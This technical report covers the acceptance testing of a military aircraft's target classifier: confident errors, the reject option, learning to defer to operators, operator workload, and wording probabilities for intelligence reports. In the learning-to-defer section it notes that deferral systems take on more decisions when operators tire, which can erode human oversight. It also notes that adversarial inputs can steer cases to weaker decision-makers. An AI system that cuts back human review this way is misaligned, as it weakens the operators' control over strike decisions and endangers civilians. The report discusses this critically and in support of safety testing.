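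Separately trained copies of a model can also flag very different numbers of outliers. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), four copies judged the same 1,345 radar images by their distance from the training images, and the share flagged as outliers ranged from 48 to 92 percent depending on the copy. The models generally classified these images well, so operators would have reviewed many of the flagged images unnecessarily. Testers need to evaluate the exact copy that will be deployed and repeat the test after any retraining.

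### Unknown objects that resemble known ones

A tracked bulldozer is a harder test than a tree because it shares many features with an armored vehicle. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied unknown objects of this kind in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. They measured what share of the objects that scored at least 0.9 were accepted as known by each method.

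A network that is better at recognizing known objects can still accept more unknown ones. In photographs of aircraft, with 50 types known and 50 unknown, a rule based on the highest score accepted 48 percent of the confident unknowns when it used ResNet50, an older network, and 87 percent when it used the newer DINOv2. DINOv2 was far better at recognizing the known types.

Chen and colleagues propose checking whether there is enough evidence that an object belongs to its predicted class. The image must be close to training images of that class, and closer to them than to those of any other class. Most of its neighbors must belong to the class, and the class average must be clearly nearer to the image than the next-nearest class average. The method combines the weakest of these results with a residual, so a strong result on one check cannot make up for failing another. The next table uses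 thresholds at which all three methods reject the same share of known objects.

| Images | Known objects rejected | Confident unknowns accepted: highest score | Residual (ViM) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| ImageNet objects | 24% | 85% | 36% | 34% |

The improvement over the highest score is large for aircraft and ImageNet objects, but most of it comes from the residual. Rejecting 70 percent of known objects would send the patrol's operator 420 images an hour, but the operator can judge only 180. At the 24 percent setting, the operator could keep up, but the system would still accept a third of the unknown objects it labels with high confidence. No method can separate an unknown object from a known class if their features fully overlap.

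### Deliberate deception

According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI testing, the Pentagon's review of an autonomous weapon covers plans for testing under realistic conditions, including possible adversarial action. Zhou and colleagues write that radar target recognition must withstand deliberately altered inputs and electronic jamming, among other things.

Calibration on randomly chosen images is a poor guide to how a classifier will handle disguises and decoys. A classifier might make confident errors on only one random image in 1,000, but an enemy who finds a disguise that works can put it on every vehicle. Decoys can also make a confidence score meaningless. If there are 19 decoys for every real armored vehicle and the camera cannot tell them apart, an object that looks armored has a 5 percent chance of being real, whatever its score. Better calibration cannot help the same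 camera tell them apart, though a different sensor might.

A permitted error rate is therefore a poor way to specify resistance to deception. The contract can instead specify an amount of testing effort, for example by giving an independent team 20 working days to look for errors the system makes with high confidence and requiring the supplier to address each one the team finds.

### Why testers cannot fill in the gaps

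Testers usually check a system at selected points and estimate its performance between them. This is mostly safe for physical systems, because testers can use physics to predict where performance will change suddenly, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that no comparable theory exists for most machine learning. Because a learned model's failures can be scattered through the operating conditions, estimating between test points makes the model look more predictable than it is and can miss its worst failures.

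Suppose the aircraft's classifier has an error rate of 2 percent at 3 kilometers and 4 percent at 5 kilometers. Interpolating gives an estimate of 3 percent at 4 kilometers, but the true rate could be 30 percent if the software resizes images differently at that range. Tests at 3 and 5 kilometers would not reveal this.

Shaya's radar results show a real gap of this kind, though a smoother one. Networks trained at viewing angles of 15 and 60 degrees were right about 73 percent of the time at those angles, but only 58 percent at 30 degrees and 57 percent at 45. A tester who checked only 15 and 60 degrees would have overestimated accuracy at 30 and 45 by about 15 percentage points.

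Testing every combination is not practical either. Six ranges, eight viewing directions, four times of day, four amounts of cover and five backgrounds make 3,840 combinations, which would require more than 1.1 million images at 299 each. Testers can instead draw combinations at random from those the aircraft is likely to meet. If the classifier always fails in 1 percent of them, 299 random cases have a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. Testers can then search the surrounding conditions to see how far the problem extends.

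### Limits on confident errors

The contract can limit how often the classifier wrongly answers "armored" under each changed condition and for each type of unknown object. The limit should be a share of the non-armored objects the classifier sees, because the share of "armored" answers that are wrong also depends on how many armored vehicles happen to be in the test.

The classifier makes a confident error when it labels an object "armored vehicle" with a score of 0.95 or 0.99 and the object is not one. Testers shall test the classifier separately under four changes: haze that halves the image contrast, a second camera of the same model, towns and woodland absent from the training data, and viewing angles 15 degrees steeper than any in training. Under each change, the classifier shall make no more than 5 confident errors on 1,100 non-armored vehicles and shall correctly label at least half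 of the armored vehicles. Testers shall also test it on ten types of object that belong to none of its classes and that the buyer has kept secret. At least five shall resemble armored vehicles. For each type, the classifier shall make no more than 5 confident errors on 208 images, with one image per object per patrol.

If the classifier passes, testers can be 95 percent confident that its rate of confident errors is below 1 percent under a given change and below 5 percent for a given type of unknown object. The limit for unknown objects is looser because images of unusual machinery are expensive to collect and lookalikes are hard to reject. If the aircraft met ten unknown objects an hour, a 5 percent rate would mean one confident error every two hours for the operator to catch. A classifier with a true confident-error rate of 1 percent on every type would pass all ten tests about 83 percent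 of the time.

Testers should separately count unknown objects that the software does not detect at all, as the benchmark *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) does. The software will not label an undetected bulldozer as a target, but the bulldozer's driver is still in danger if the aircraft strikes a vehicle next to it.

Simulation can add rare objects cheaply. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) inserted simulated trees and houses into real radar backgrounds to check that their detector did not mistake them for vehicles. But their earlier classifier, trained only on simulated images, correctly classified just 75 percent of real ones, so the acceptance test should use real images wherever possible.

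Ten types are a small sample. If the buyer drew them at random from a long list and the classifier passed the test for all ten, it could still fail on up to a quarter of the list. It is therefore better to choose types that the patrol is likely to meet and that have people in or around them, such as farm and construction machinery.

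## Deciding when the classifier declines and a person decides

The aircraft's contract lets the supplier choose the abstention threshold, provided that no more than 5 percent of labels are wrong and the operator receives no more than 180 images an hour. The supplier can derive a threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the burden of referrals, or pick one from measured error rates.

### Chow's rule

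Suppose a wrong label costs 20 times as much as referring an image to the operator, who always identifies the vehicle correctly. If the classifier's best answer is right with probability *p*, giving that answer has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*), while a referral costs 1. The system should answer when

20(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, so *p* ≥ 0.95

For the vehicle under the trees, *p* is 0.63 and answering has an expected loss of 7.4, so the system should refer the image. If the loss from a referral is a fraction *c* of the loss from an error, the threshold for answering is 1 − *c*. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold *p* is on. Values of 0.96 and 0.99 lead to the same decision, so calibration matters most for scores near the threshold,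 which is 0.95 here.

Some errors are worse than others. Suppose labeling a civilian vehicle as armored carries a penalty of 100 and any other mistake carries a penalty of 5. With scores of 0.96 for armored vehicle, 0.02 for truck and 0.02 for civilian vehicle, the answer "armored vehicle" has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.1. The system should refer this image, even though its top score is above 0.95. With scores of 0.90, 0.10 and 0 for the same three classes, the expected penalty of that answer is only 0.5, and the system should give it.

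Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, call this expected cost the conditional risk and prove that reducing calibration error lowers the upper bound on the error in estimating it. In one of their tests, though, temperature scaling raised the average error of the estimate from 0.28 to 1.71. A supplier should therefore check that a correction improves decisions about which images to refer, as well as that it reduces calibration error.

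Laine and Bauer (2008), in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, write that confusing hostile targets with friendly non-targets may have severe consequences that are difficult to quantify. Even so, every threshold implies how much worse an error is than a referral. Setting the threshold at 0.80 means treating an error as five times as bad as a referral, since 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5. A commander can probably judge that ratio more easily than the threshold.

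### When the scores are wrong

Chow's rule treats the classifier's score as the true probability that its answer is right. If an overconfident classifier gives 0.95 to answers that are right 85 percent of the time, each answer has an expected loss of 3, compared with 1 for a referral. If an underconfident one gives 0.90 to answers that are right 98 percent of the time, the system refers them even though answering would have an expected loss of only 0.4. A change in the base rate can cause a larger loss. On the road where one vehicle in twenty is armored, "armored vehicle, 0.95" is right half the time, so answering has an expected loss of 10.

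*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. If the aircraft's scores are too high mainly for armored vehicles, it could require a score of 0.97 for "armored vehicle" and 0.85 for "civilian vehicle".

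### Selective risk against coverage

The supplier can measure how many errors remain at each threshold instead of relying on the scores as probabilities. The next table shows the results, scaled to 600 detections an hour, for the classifier that met the original 5-point calibration margin on 10,000 images.

| Threshold | Coverage | Referrals an hour | Selective risk | Wrong labels an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
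| None | 100% | 0 | 14.2% | 85 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 30 | 12.5% | 71 |
| 0.7 | 88% | 72 | 10.4% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 78% | 132 | 8.0% | 37 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 240 | 5.0% | 18 |

This classifier cannot meet the contract. Only the 0.9 threshold reduces wrong labels to 5 percent, but at that threshold the classifier refers 240 images an hour, above the limit of 180. Even an adequately calibrated classifier can be so inaccurate that it must refer more images than the available staff can review.

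Each referral also removes fewer errors, on average, as the threshold rises. The first 30 referrals remove 14 wrong labels, or about one for every two images. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 108 referrals and removes 19 more wrong labels, or about one for every six images. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's explanation that the slope of this trade-off equals the penalty for a referral as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If the probabilities are accurate, additional referrals at a threshold of 0.95 remove only about one error for every 20 images.

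### Turning a threshold into a guarantee

A measured selective risk of 5.0 percent may be partly luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method for choosing a threshold with a proven limit on the true risk:

1. Set aside *m* labeled images that played no part in training, and sort them by score.
2. Use the score of the middle image as a trial threshold. Count the images at or above it, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
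3. Find the error rate *b* at which *k* or fewer errors in *n* images would be very unlikely:

 Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ *m*⌉

4. If *b* is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the range each time and stop after ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ trials.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* images from *n*, and δ is the allowed chance that the limit is wrong. The formula divides δ by the number of trials because each trial adds another chance of a lucky result. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, there are 14 trials. The classifier in the table made 300 errors on the 6,000 images it accepted at the 0.9 threshold, which is only enough to prove a limit of about 5.8 percent. To prove a limit of 5 percent with 6,000 accepted images, it could make no more than about 255 errors.

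Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that was wrong on 6.5 percent of images. With a target error rate of 1 percent and δ = 0.001, the system labeled 78.6 percent of new images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. On ImageNet, thresholds on the plain softmax score worked much better than Monte Carlo dropout. When each method labeled 60 percent of the images, the error rate was 10 percent with softmax and more than 20 percent with dropout.

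The method uses scores only to rank images, so it works even if every score is too high. As with conformal prediction, though, the guarantee no longer holds in fog or when the base rate changes, and the error limit applies only on average across all accepted images.

### Ambiguous objects and unknown objects

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) separates "ambiguity rejection", for cases where mistakes are likely, from "novelty rejection", for cases unlike the training data. Military researchers have made the same distinction. *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations* uses "non-declaration" for an object that resembles several known classes and "out-of-library" for one that resembles none. It identifies out-of-library objects by their Mahalanobis distance and non-declarations with measures from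 information theory.

Chow's rule deals only with ambiguity between known classes. If a classifier has no class for combine harvesters, every label it can give one is wrong, so answering carries a penalty of 20 however high the score. When Chen and colleagues tested a rule based on the highest score with bird photographs, it accepted 16 percent of all unknown birds but 44 percent of those that scored at least 0.9. The overall rate therefore understated how often the rule accepted high-scoring unknown birds, the errors a user would be most likely to act on.

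Testers should therefore report results for ambiguity and unknown objects separately. For ambiguity, they should test the system on known vehicles that are far away or half hidden, and report selective risk and coverage. For unknown objects, they should report the share that the system labels instead of declining. If a combined test produced 1,000 labels, with 30 mistakes on known vehicles and 20 on combine harvesters, the error rate would be 5 percent and the system would pass, even if it had labeled every harvester in the test.

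The system should also tell the operator why it declined, because a closer pass may resolve a blur but will not help the classifier name an unfamiliar machine. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should resolve their uncertainty instead of simply declining. But the best of the six models tested identified the right source of uncertainty in only 55 percent of cases, and most too often attributed their uncertainty to an ambiguous question. Image classifiers may do better or worse, so testers should check the stated reasons as well as the labels.

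### Learning where the operator is likely to be right

Chow's rule, as derived above, assumes a perfect operator. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) identifies dropping this assumption as one of the main differences between plain rejection and learning to defer. If the operator is right with probability *q*, a referral costs 1 + 20(1 − *q*). It is cheaper than answering when

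1 + 20(1 − *q*) < 20(1 − *p*), so *q* − *p* > 0.05

The system should refer an image only if the operator is more than 5 percentage points more likely to be right than the classifier. If the classifier is 90 percent likely to be right about a tractor and the operator 99 percent, the system should refer the image. For the vehicle under the trees, an operator who sees the same blurred crop might be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the classifier. That 2-point difference is too small to justify the operator's time, but a label that is wrong 37 percent of the time is not acceptable either. Standard learning to defer only allows the classifier or the operator to decide, but the aircraft can also make a closer pass or leave the vehicle unlabeled.

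*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a method for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. The network has one output for each class and an extra output, "defer", and softmax runs over all of them. The training loss is the usual penalty for the correct class, plus the negative logarithm of the softmax share for "defer" if the operator identified the image correctly. Training therefore raises the "defer" output on the kinds of image that operators tend to get right. The system refers an image to the operator if "defer" is at least as large as every class output.

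Training a deferral rule, which decides when the classifier hands an image to an operator, requires operators' answers to the training images. Answering 10,000 images once, at 20 seconds each, takes about 56 hours. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that developers can train good deferral rules with substantially fewer expert answers. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most researchers study one model and one person and train the rule on recorded answers. Military crews rotate, so a rule fitted to one operator's strengths may refer the wrong images to the next operator.

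An operator's accuracy also changes during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule depends on the time within a session and whether the person's recent answers were right.

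They tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people labeling CIFAR-10 photographs. The combined accuracy of person and machine was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Withholding all feedback about the person's answers lowered combined accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. That is encouraging for the aircraft, because nobody may ever confirm what a vehicle on patrol was.

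In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) also model how each referral tires the person who receives it. Their system was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage. However, the human experts were simulated, and their chance of error depended on their workload but not on the image. This is a serious weakness for the aircraft, because its operator would mostly receive images of blurred or half-hidden vehicles.

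Both systems label more cases themselves when the person becomes less reliable. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight if the model is wrong. When an operator is tired, a weapon system should instead alert the crew or leave more vehicles unlabeled.

### What one operator can review

The operator can review 180 images an hour, but only 90 if other duties take half of each hour. Setting the threshold slightly above 0.8 sends the operator a quarter of the detections, or 150 an hour. An operator with no other duties can keep up, but one who is free half the time falls behind by 60 images every hour. After two hours, 120 images are waiting, and the newest will wait 80 minutes.

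Even an operator who keeps up on average will have a queue. If referrals arrive at random and each takes *s* seconds, the average wait is

ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. At 120 referrals an hour, ρ is two thirds and the average wait is 20 seconds. It rises to 50 seconds at 150 referrals and 170 seconds at 170. At the contract's limit of 180, the queue has no stable length. Vehicles also travel in groups, so real waits will be longer. If the system refers all ten vehicles in a convoy at once, the last image waits three minutes. A limit of 120 an hour is more realistic for a full-time reviewer, with a further limit for any five minutes.

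The half-time reviewer could handle the 72 images an hour referred at a threshold of 0.7, but 10.4 percent of labels would then be wrong. Reducing wrong labels to 5 percent would require either three half-time reviewers to handle 240 referrals an hour or a better classifier.

If the number of reviews is fixed, the system should refer the images for which a review prevents the most harm. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets two score thresholds for a yes-or-no question and sends everything between them to a person. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best images to review are those scored closest to 0.5, where a review prevents half an error on average. The vehicle under the trees has a combined score of 0.91 for "military", so reviewing it prevents only 0.09 errors on average.

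This changes when one error is worse than the other. Suppose calling a civilian vehicle "military" carries a loss of 100 and the reverse a loss of 5. For a score *p* for "military", the expected loss is 100(1 − *p*) for answering "military" and 5*p* for answering "civilian", and the system would give the answer with the lower expected loss. That loss is highest at a score of about 0.95, where a review prevents an average loss of 4.8, compared with 2.5 at a score of 0.5. The operator should therefore see many images that the classifier scores as almost certainly military. Muric and Minton assume perfect calibration and perfect reviewers, and a real review prevents less loss.

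The threshold can also depend on the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) increases the penalty for each referral to account for the delay it causes later cases. If a backlog raises the penalty from 1 to 4, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.80. When the queue is full, the system has to give its own answer. That may be acceptable for language models answering questions, which the paper studied, but on the aircraft it would allow less certain labels when the operator is busiest. It is safer to keep the threshold fixed and leave the excess vehicles unlabeled.

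### How deferral fails

The limit on referrals stops a supplier from meeting the error limit by having the classifier decline nearly everything. The supplier could still get around this if the software dropped images without labeling or referring them, so the contract has to require the supplier to account for every detection.

Abstention can also concentrate in certain places. Suppose 60 of the 600 vehicles are in villages, and the system refers 48 of them but only 102 of the other 540. The overall referral rate is an acceptable 25 percent, but the rate in the villages is 80 percent. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on AI discrimination, explains that uncertainty tends to be highest for groups that are rare in the training data, so abstention can widen existing gaps.

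A stricter threshold can make the labels a classifier still gives less accurate for such a group. Suppose the classifier is right about 60 of 100 vehicles in villages, but only 20 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones have high scores. If it gives only high-scoring answers, its accuracy falls from 60 to 40 percent. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in a set of face photographs. In a language task, halving the share of cases answered raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the group with the lowest accuracy, but from 77 to 95 percent for the next lowest. Training the classifier to be similarly accurate across groups before letting it decline largely solved the problem, but developers had to know which group each training example belonged to.

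Referred images may be as hard for people as for the classifier. At a threshold of 0.8, the aircraft refers 132 images an hour, and the classifier would have labeled 64 percent of them correctly. If operators label 70 percent correctly, their 44 minutes of work prevents only about 8 errors, and the classifier and operators together mislabel 12.8 percent of all vehicles. If operators label 95 percent correctly, the combined error rate is 7.3 percent. The selective risk is 8 percent in both cases, so a limit on it does not distinguish them.

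An opponent can also exploit abstention. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes how altered inputs can steer cases to a less accurate decision-maker. Abstaining more readily is a possible defense, but *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that it reduces performance on ordinary inputs, whatever method selects the cases to decline. An opponent can overload the operator just by adding ambiguous objects. If referrals rise from the usual 150 an hour to 210, the full-time reviewer can no longer keep up. A system that lowers its threshold as the queue grows would then give doubtful labels that it should withhold.

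The numbers in these clauses are placeholders for the buyer to replace:

| Failure | Sign in test data | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| The system declines nearly everything | Very low selective risk, but few armored vehicles labeled | The system shall label or refer every detection. It shall refer no more than 120 in any hour and 12 in any five minutes, and correctly label at least 60 percent of armored vehicles. |
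| Abstention concentrates in one group | A much higher referral or error rate for one vehicle type, terrain or region | In each listed group of at least 500 vehicles, the system shall refer no more than 40 percent, and no more than 8 percent of its labels shall be wrong. |
| Referred images are as hard for people | Operators do little better than the withheld labels on the same images | Operators shall judge 500 referred images at 20 seconds each. From these results, testers shall estimate the combined error rate, which shall not exceed 8 percent of all detections. |
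| An opponent causes abstentions | Referrals jump in trials with decoys, smoke or disguised vehicles | Above the referral limit, the system shall alert the operator, keep its threshold unchanged and mark the excess vehicles "unclassified". |

In ordinary conditions, a system that exceeds the five-minute limit fails the test. Under attack, it may exceed the limit, but it must then respond as the "unclassified" rule in the last clause requires.

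### Does abstention protect civilians?

The case for abstention is that when the classifier withholds doubtful labels, the map shows fewer civilian vehicles as armored. In the table of thresholds, a threshold of 0.9 cuts wrong labels from 85 an hour to 18.

The case against referring decisions to a person is that the errors move to someone who lacks the time to catch them. If a half-time reviewer tries to clear all 240 referrals, each gets 7.5 seconds instead of 20, and a hurried person is more likely to accept whatever the machine suggests. Responsibility also moves to the operator, whose approval is on record. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

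The objection is right about referral, which protects civilians only if the reviewer has enough time and can see something the classifier could not. But withholding the label protects civilians even when nobody looks at the image, provided that no one may strike an unclassified vehicle. The contract should require that a vehicle stay unclassified until a person has identified it, and that its image be removed from the queue when it is too old to be useful.

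That protection also lets some real targets through. If a half-time reviewer receives 150 referrals an hour, 60 expire unseen. If half of those show armored vehicles, 30 get past the patrol every hour and may attack the troops or civilians it was sent to protect. The system should log every expired image so that commanders can see how many go unreviewed and decide whether to add reviewers.

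## Wording uncertainty with the standards of intelligence analysis

When the aircraft reports "armored vehicle, 0.85" to a headquarters, the staff need to know how likely the label is to be right and how good the evidence for that figure is. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly using words instead of scores. A buyer could apply their standards to an AI system's reports.

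### From "serious possibility" to a scale

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), traced the problem to a US estimate of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent, who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman of the State Department's planning staff took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

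Kent and a colleague first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels between impossibility and certainty. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision.

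Photo interpreters, whose work was closest to the aircraft's, used the same words differently from Kent. They called an identification "possible" if it was more likely than the alternatives, which Kent would have called "probable". They called it "probable" if the alternatives looked quite doubtful, which Kent would have called "almost certain". Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

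In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began a trial of giving odds as percentages in two of its major product lines, according to a CIA history. Letters beside the percentages showed the analyst's confidence in the source material, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University. The agency later ended the trial, though some of its reports continued to give odds as numbers.

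### The current scales

The US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British scale, or "probability yardstick", is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the scale from NATO's 2016 doctrine.

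| United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to about 5% | – |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% | Highly unlikely, under 10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to under 50% | Even chance, 40–60% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely, about 55–75% | Likely, 60–90% |
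| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% | Highly likely, over 90% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to under 100% | – |

In July 2026, an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists still listed the US directive under its 2015 date. A program that uses the NATO scale should check for a newer edition.

The scales can assign different terms to the same probability. A score of 0.85 is "very likely" on the US scale but "likely" in NATO doctrine. The British yardstick has no term for 0.77, and the US scale has two for exactly 0.80. An analyst can settle such cases by judgment, but a software contract has to specify which scale to use and how to word scores that fall in a gap or on a boundary.

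### Likelihood and confidence in the basis

Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and a second, bent coin has never been tossed. A sensible person might put the chance of heads at 50 percent for both. But ten new tosses of each coin would barely change the estimate for the first, while they could change the estimate for the bent one a great deal.

The US and British standards distinguish likelihood, the chance that a statement is true, from analytic confidence, which concerns the basis for that estimate. Under the US directive, confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain where the remaining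 uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

The US directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst would write "The vehicle is very likely armored. We have moderate confidence in this judgment", and then give the reasons.

Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who predicts that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then states low confidence in the prediction. It calls this nonsensical because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. It also reports that the 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them, so agencies applied different criteria. Analysts and readers were still confused after the 2015 revision required likelihood and confidence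 to be stated in separate sentences.

A statement of low confidence should widen the range of probabilities that a reader considers plausible. In two experiments reported in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022), confidence terms instead had a greater effect on how high or low readers placed the estimate than on how wide they made the range. The experiments had 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the analysts made this mistake as well as laypeople.

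### How readers interpret the words

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between each participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 60 to 90 percent and the official range is 55 to 80 percent, the overlap is 20 points, the span is 35 points and the agreement is 57 percent.

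| How participants could see the official percentages | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| By pointing at the word with the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

A glossary evidently helps little if readers have to open it. Only 47 percent of the participants given the link clicked on it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight sentences.

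Mandel and Irwin tested the NATO scale on 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Everyone saw the scale before reading a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, but some saw it without its percentages. Among those who had seen the percentages, 40 percent of people who read only a word in the forecast gave a best estimate in the intended range, compared with 69 percent of those who read the range, either alone or with the word. For people who read only a word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50 percent.

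The last result may exaggerate the problem because the forecast was that half of the civilians would survive or die, and the word "half" could have prompted some answers of 50 percent. But people who saw numbers read the same sentence and rarely answered 50 percent, and numbers still did better after the researchers removed everyone who answered about 50 percent.

Another remedy is to change the official ranges to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings people already gave the terms, and readers understood these scales better than the official ones. Printing the number is simpler if a machine already produces one.

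### The case for plain numbers

If numbers alone work as well as words with numbers, the words seem unnecessary. They can also convey advice the writer did not intend, which is a serious drawback in a report that may lead to a strike. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the opposite.

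PHIA replies that a figure such as 55 percent looks too precise, because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. A former analyst similarly argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that nobody can forecast human behavior so finely, and that a yardstick with four steps would be more usable than one with seven. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), whose research included 407 national security officials, found that people became more overconfident when they expressed their own estimates as numbers, especially if they were poor at estimating.

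Later evidence suggests that the choice matters less for accuracy. A standard vocabulary does not make the judgments behind it accurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) collected more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 officials. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. These were quick survey answers, and real assessments may be better. The paper cites an analysis that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit.

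Training helped a little. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. An official who answered "50 percent" to every question would have scored 0.250, which is better than either group's average.

False precision is less of a concern with a classifier, because testers can compare its scores with thousands of known answers. The contract also limits the classifier to six fixed scores. A headquarters that uses verbal terms can print one beside the number, as in "very likely (85 percent)", but the number should always appear.

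### Building a second part for the classifier

A calibrated score plays the role of likelihood. Nothing in the score shows how good its basis is, since a classifier can answer "0.85" in clear air and in haze. The second part of the report therefore has to come from other evidence, which the software can turn into a rating by fixed rules. The limits here are placeholders:

| Evidence | High | Moderate | Low |
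|---|---|---|---|
| Image and sensor | No fault, less than a quarter of the vehicle hidden | No fault, up to half hidden | A camera fault, or more than half hidden |
| Training and test data | At least 500 test answers with this label and score | 100 to 499 such answers | Fewer than 100, or an image too far from the training images |
| Current conditions | All within the specified operating conditions | One outside them, but within a range that testers tried | Any condition that nobody tested |

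The overall rating is the lowest of the three, so a sharp image cannot make up for untested weather.

Suppose the aircraft makes a closer pass over the vehicle under the trees. The classifier now scores it 0.85 for armored vehicle, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for civilian vehicle, and the threshold is 0.80. The report could read:

> The vehicle is very likely armored (85 percent), but it may be a military truck (11 percent) or a civilian vehicle (4 percent). These figures assume that half the vehicles in the area are armored. Confidence in the basis for this judgment is moderate. The camera is working normally, and branches hide less than a quarter of the vehicle. In testing, 521 of 620 answers with this label and score were correct. However, the camera is angled down 10 degrees more steeply than in any training image. A view from a lower angle could raise the confidence rating.

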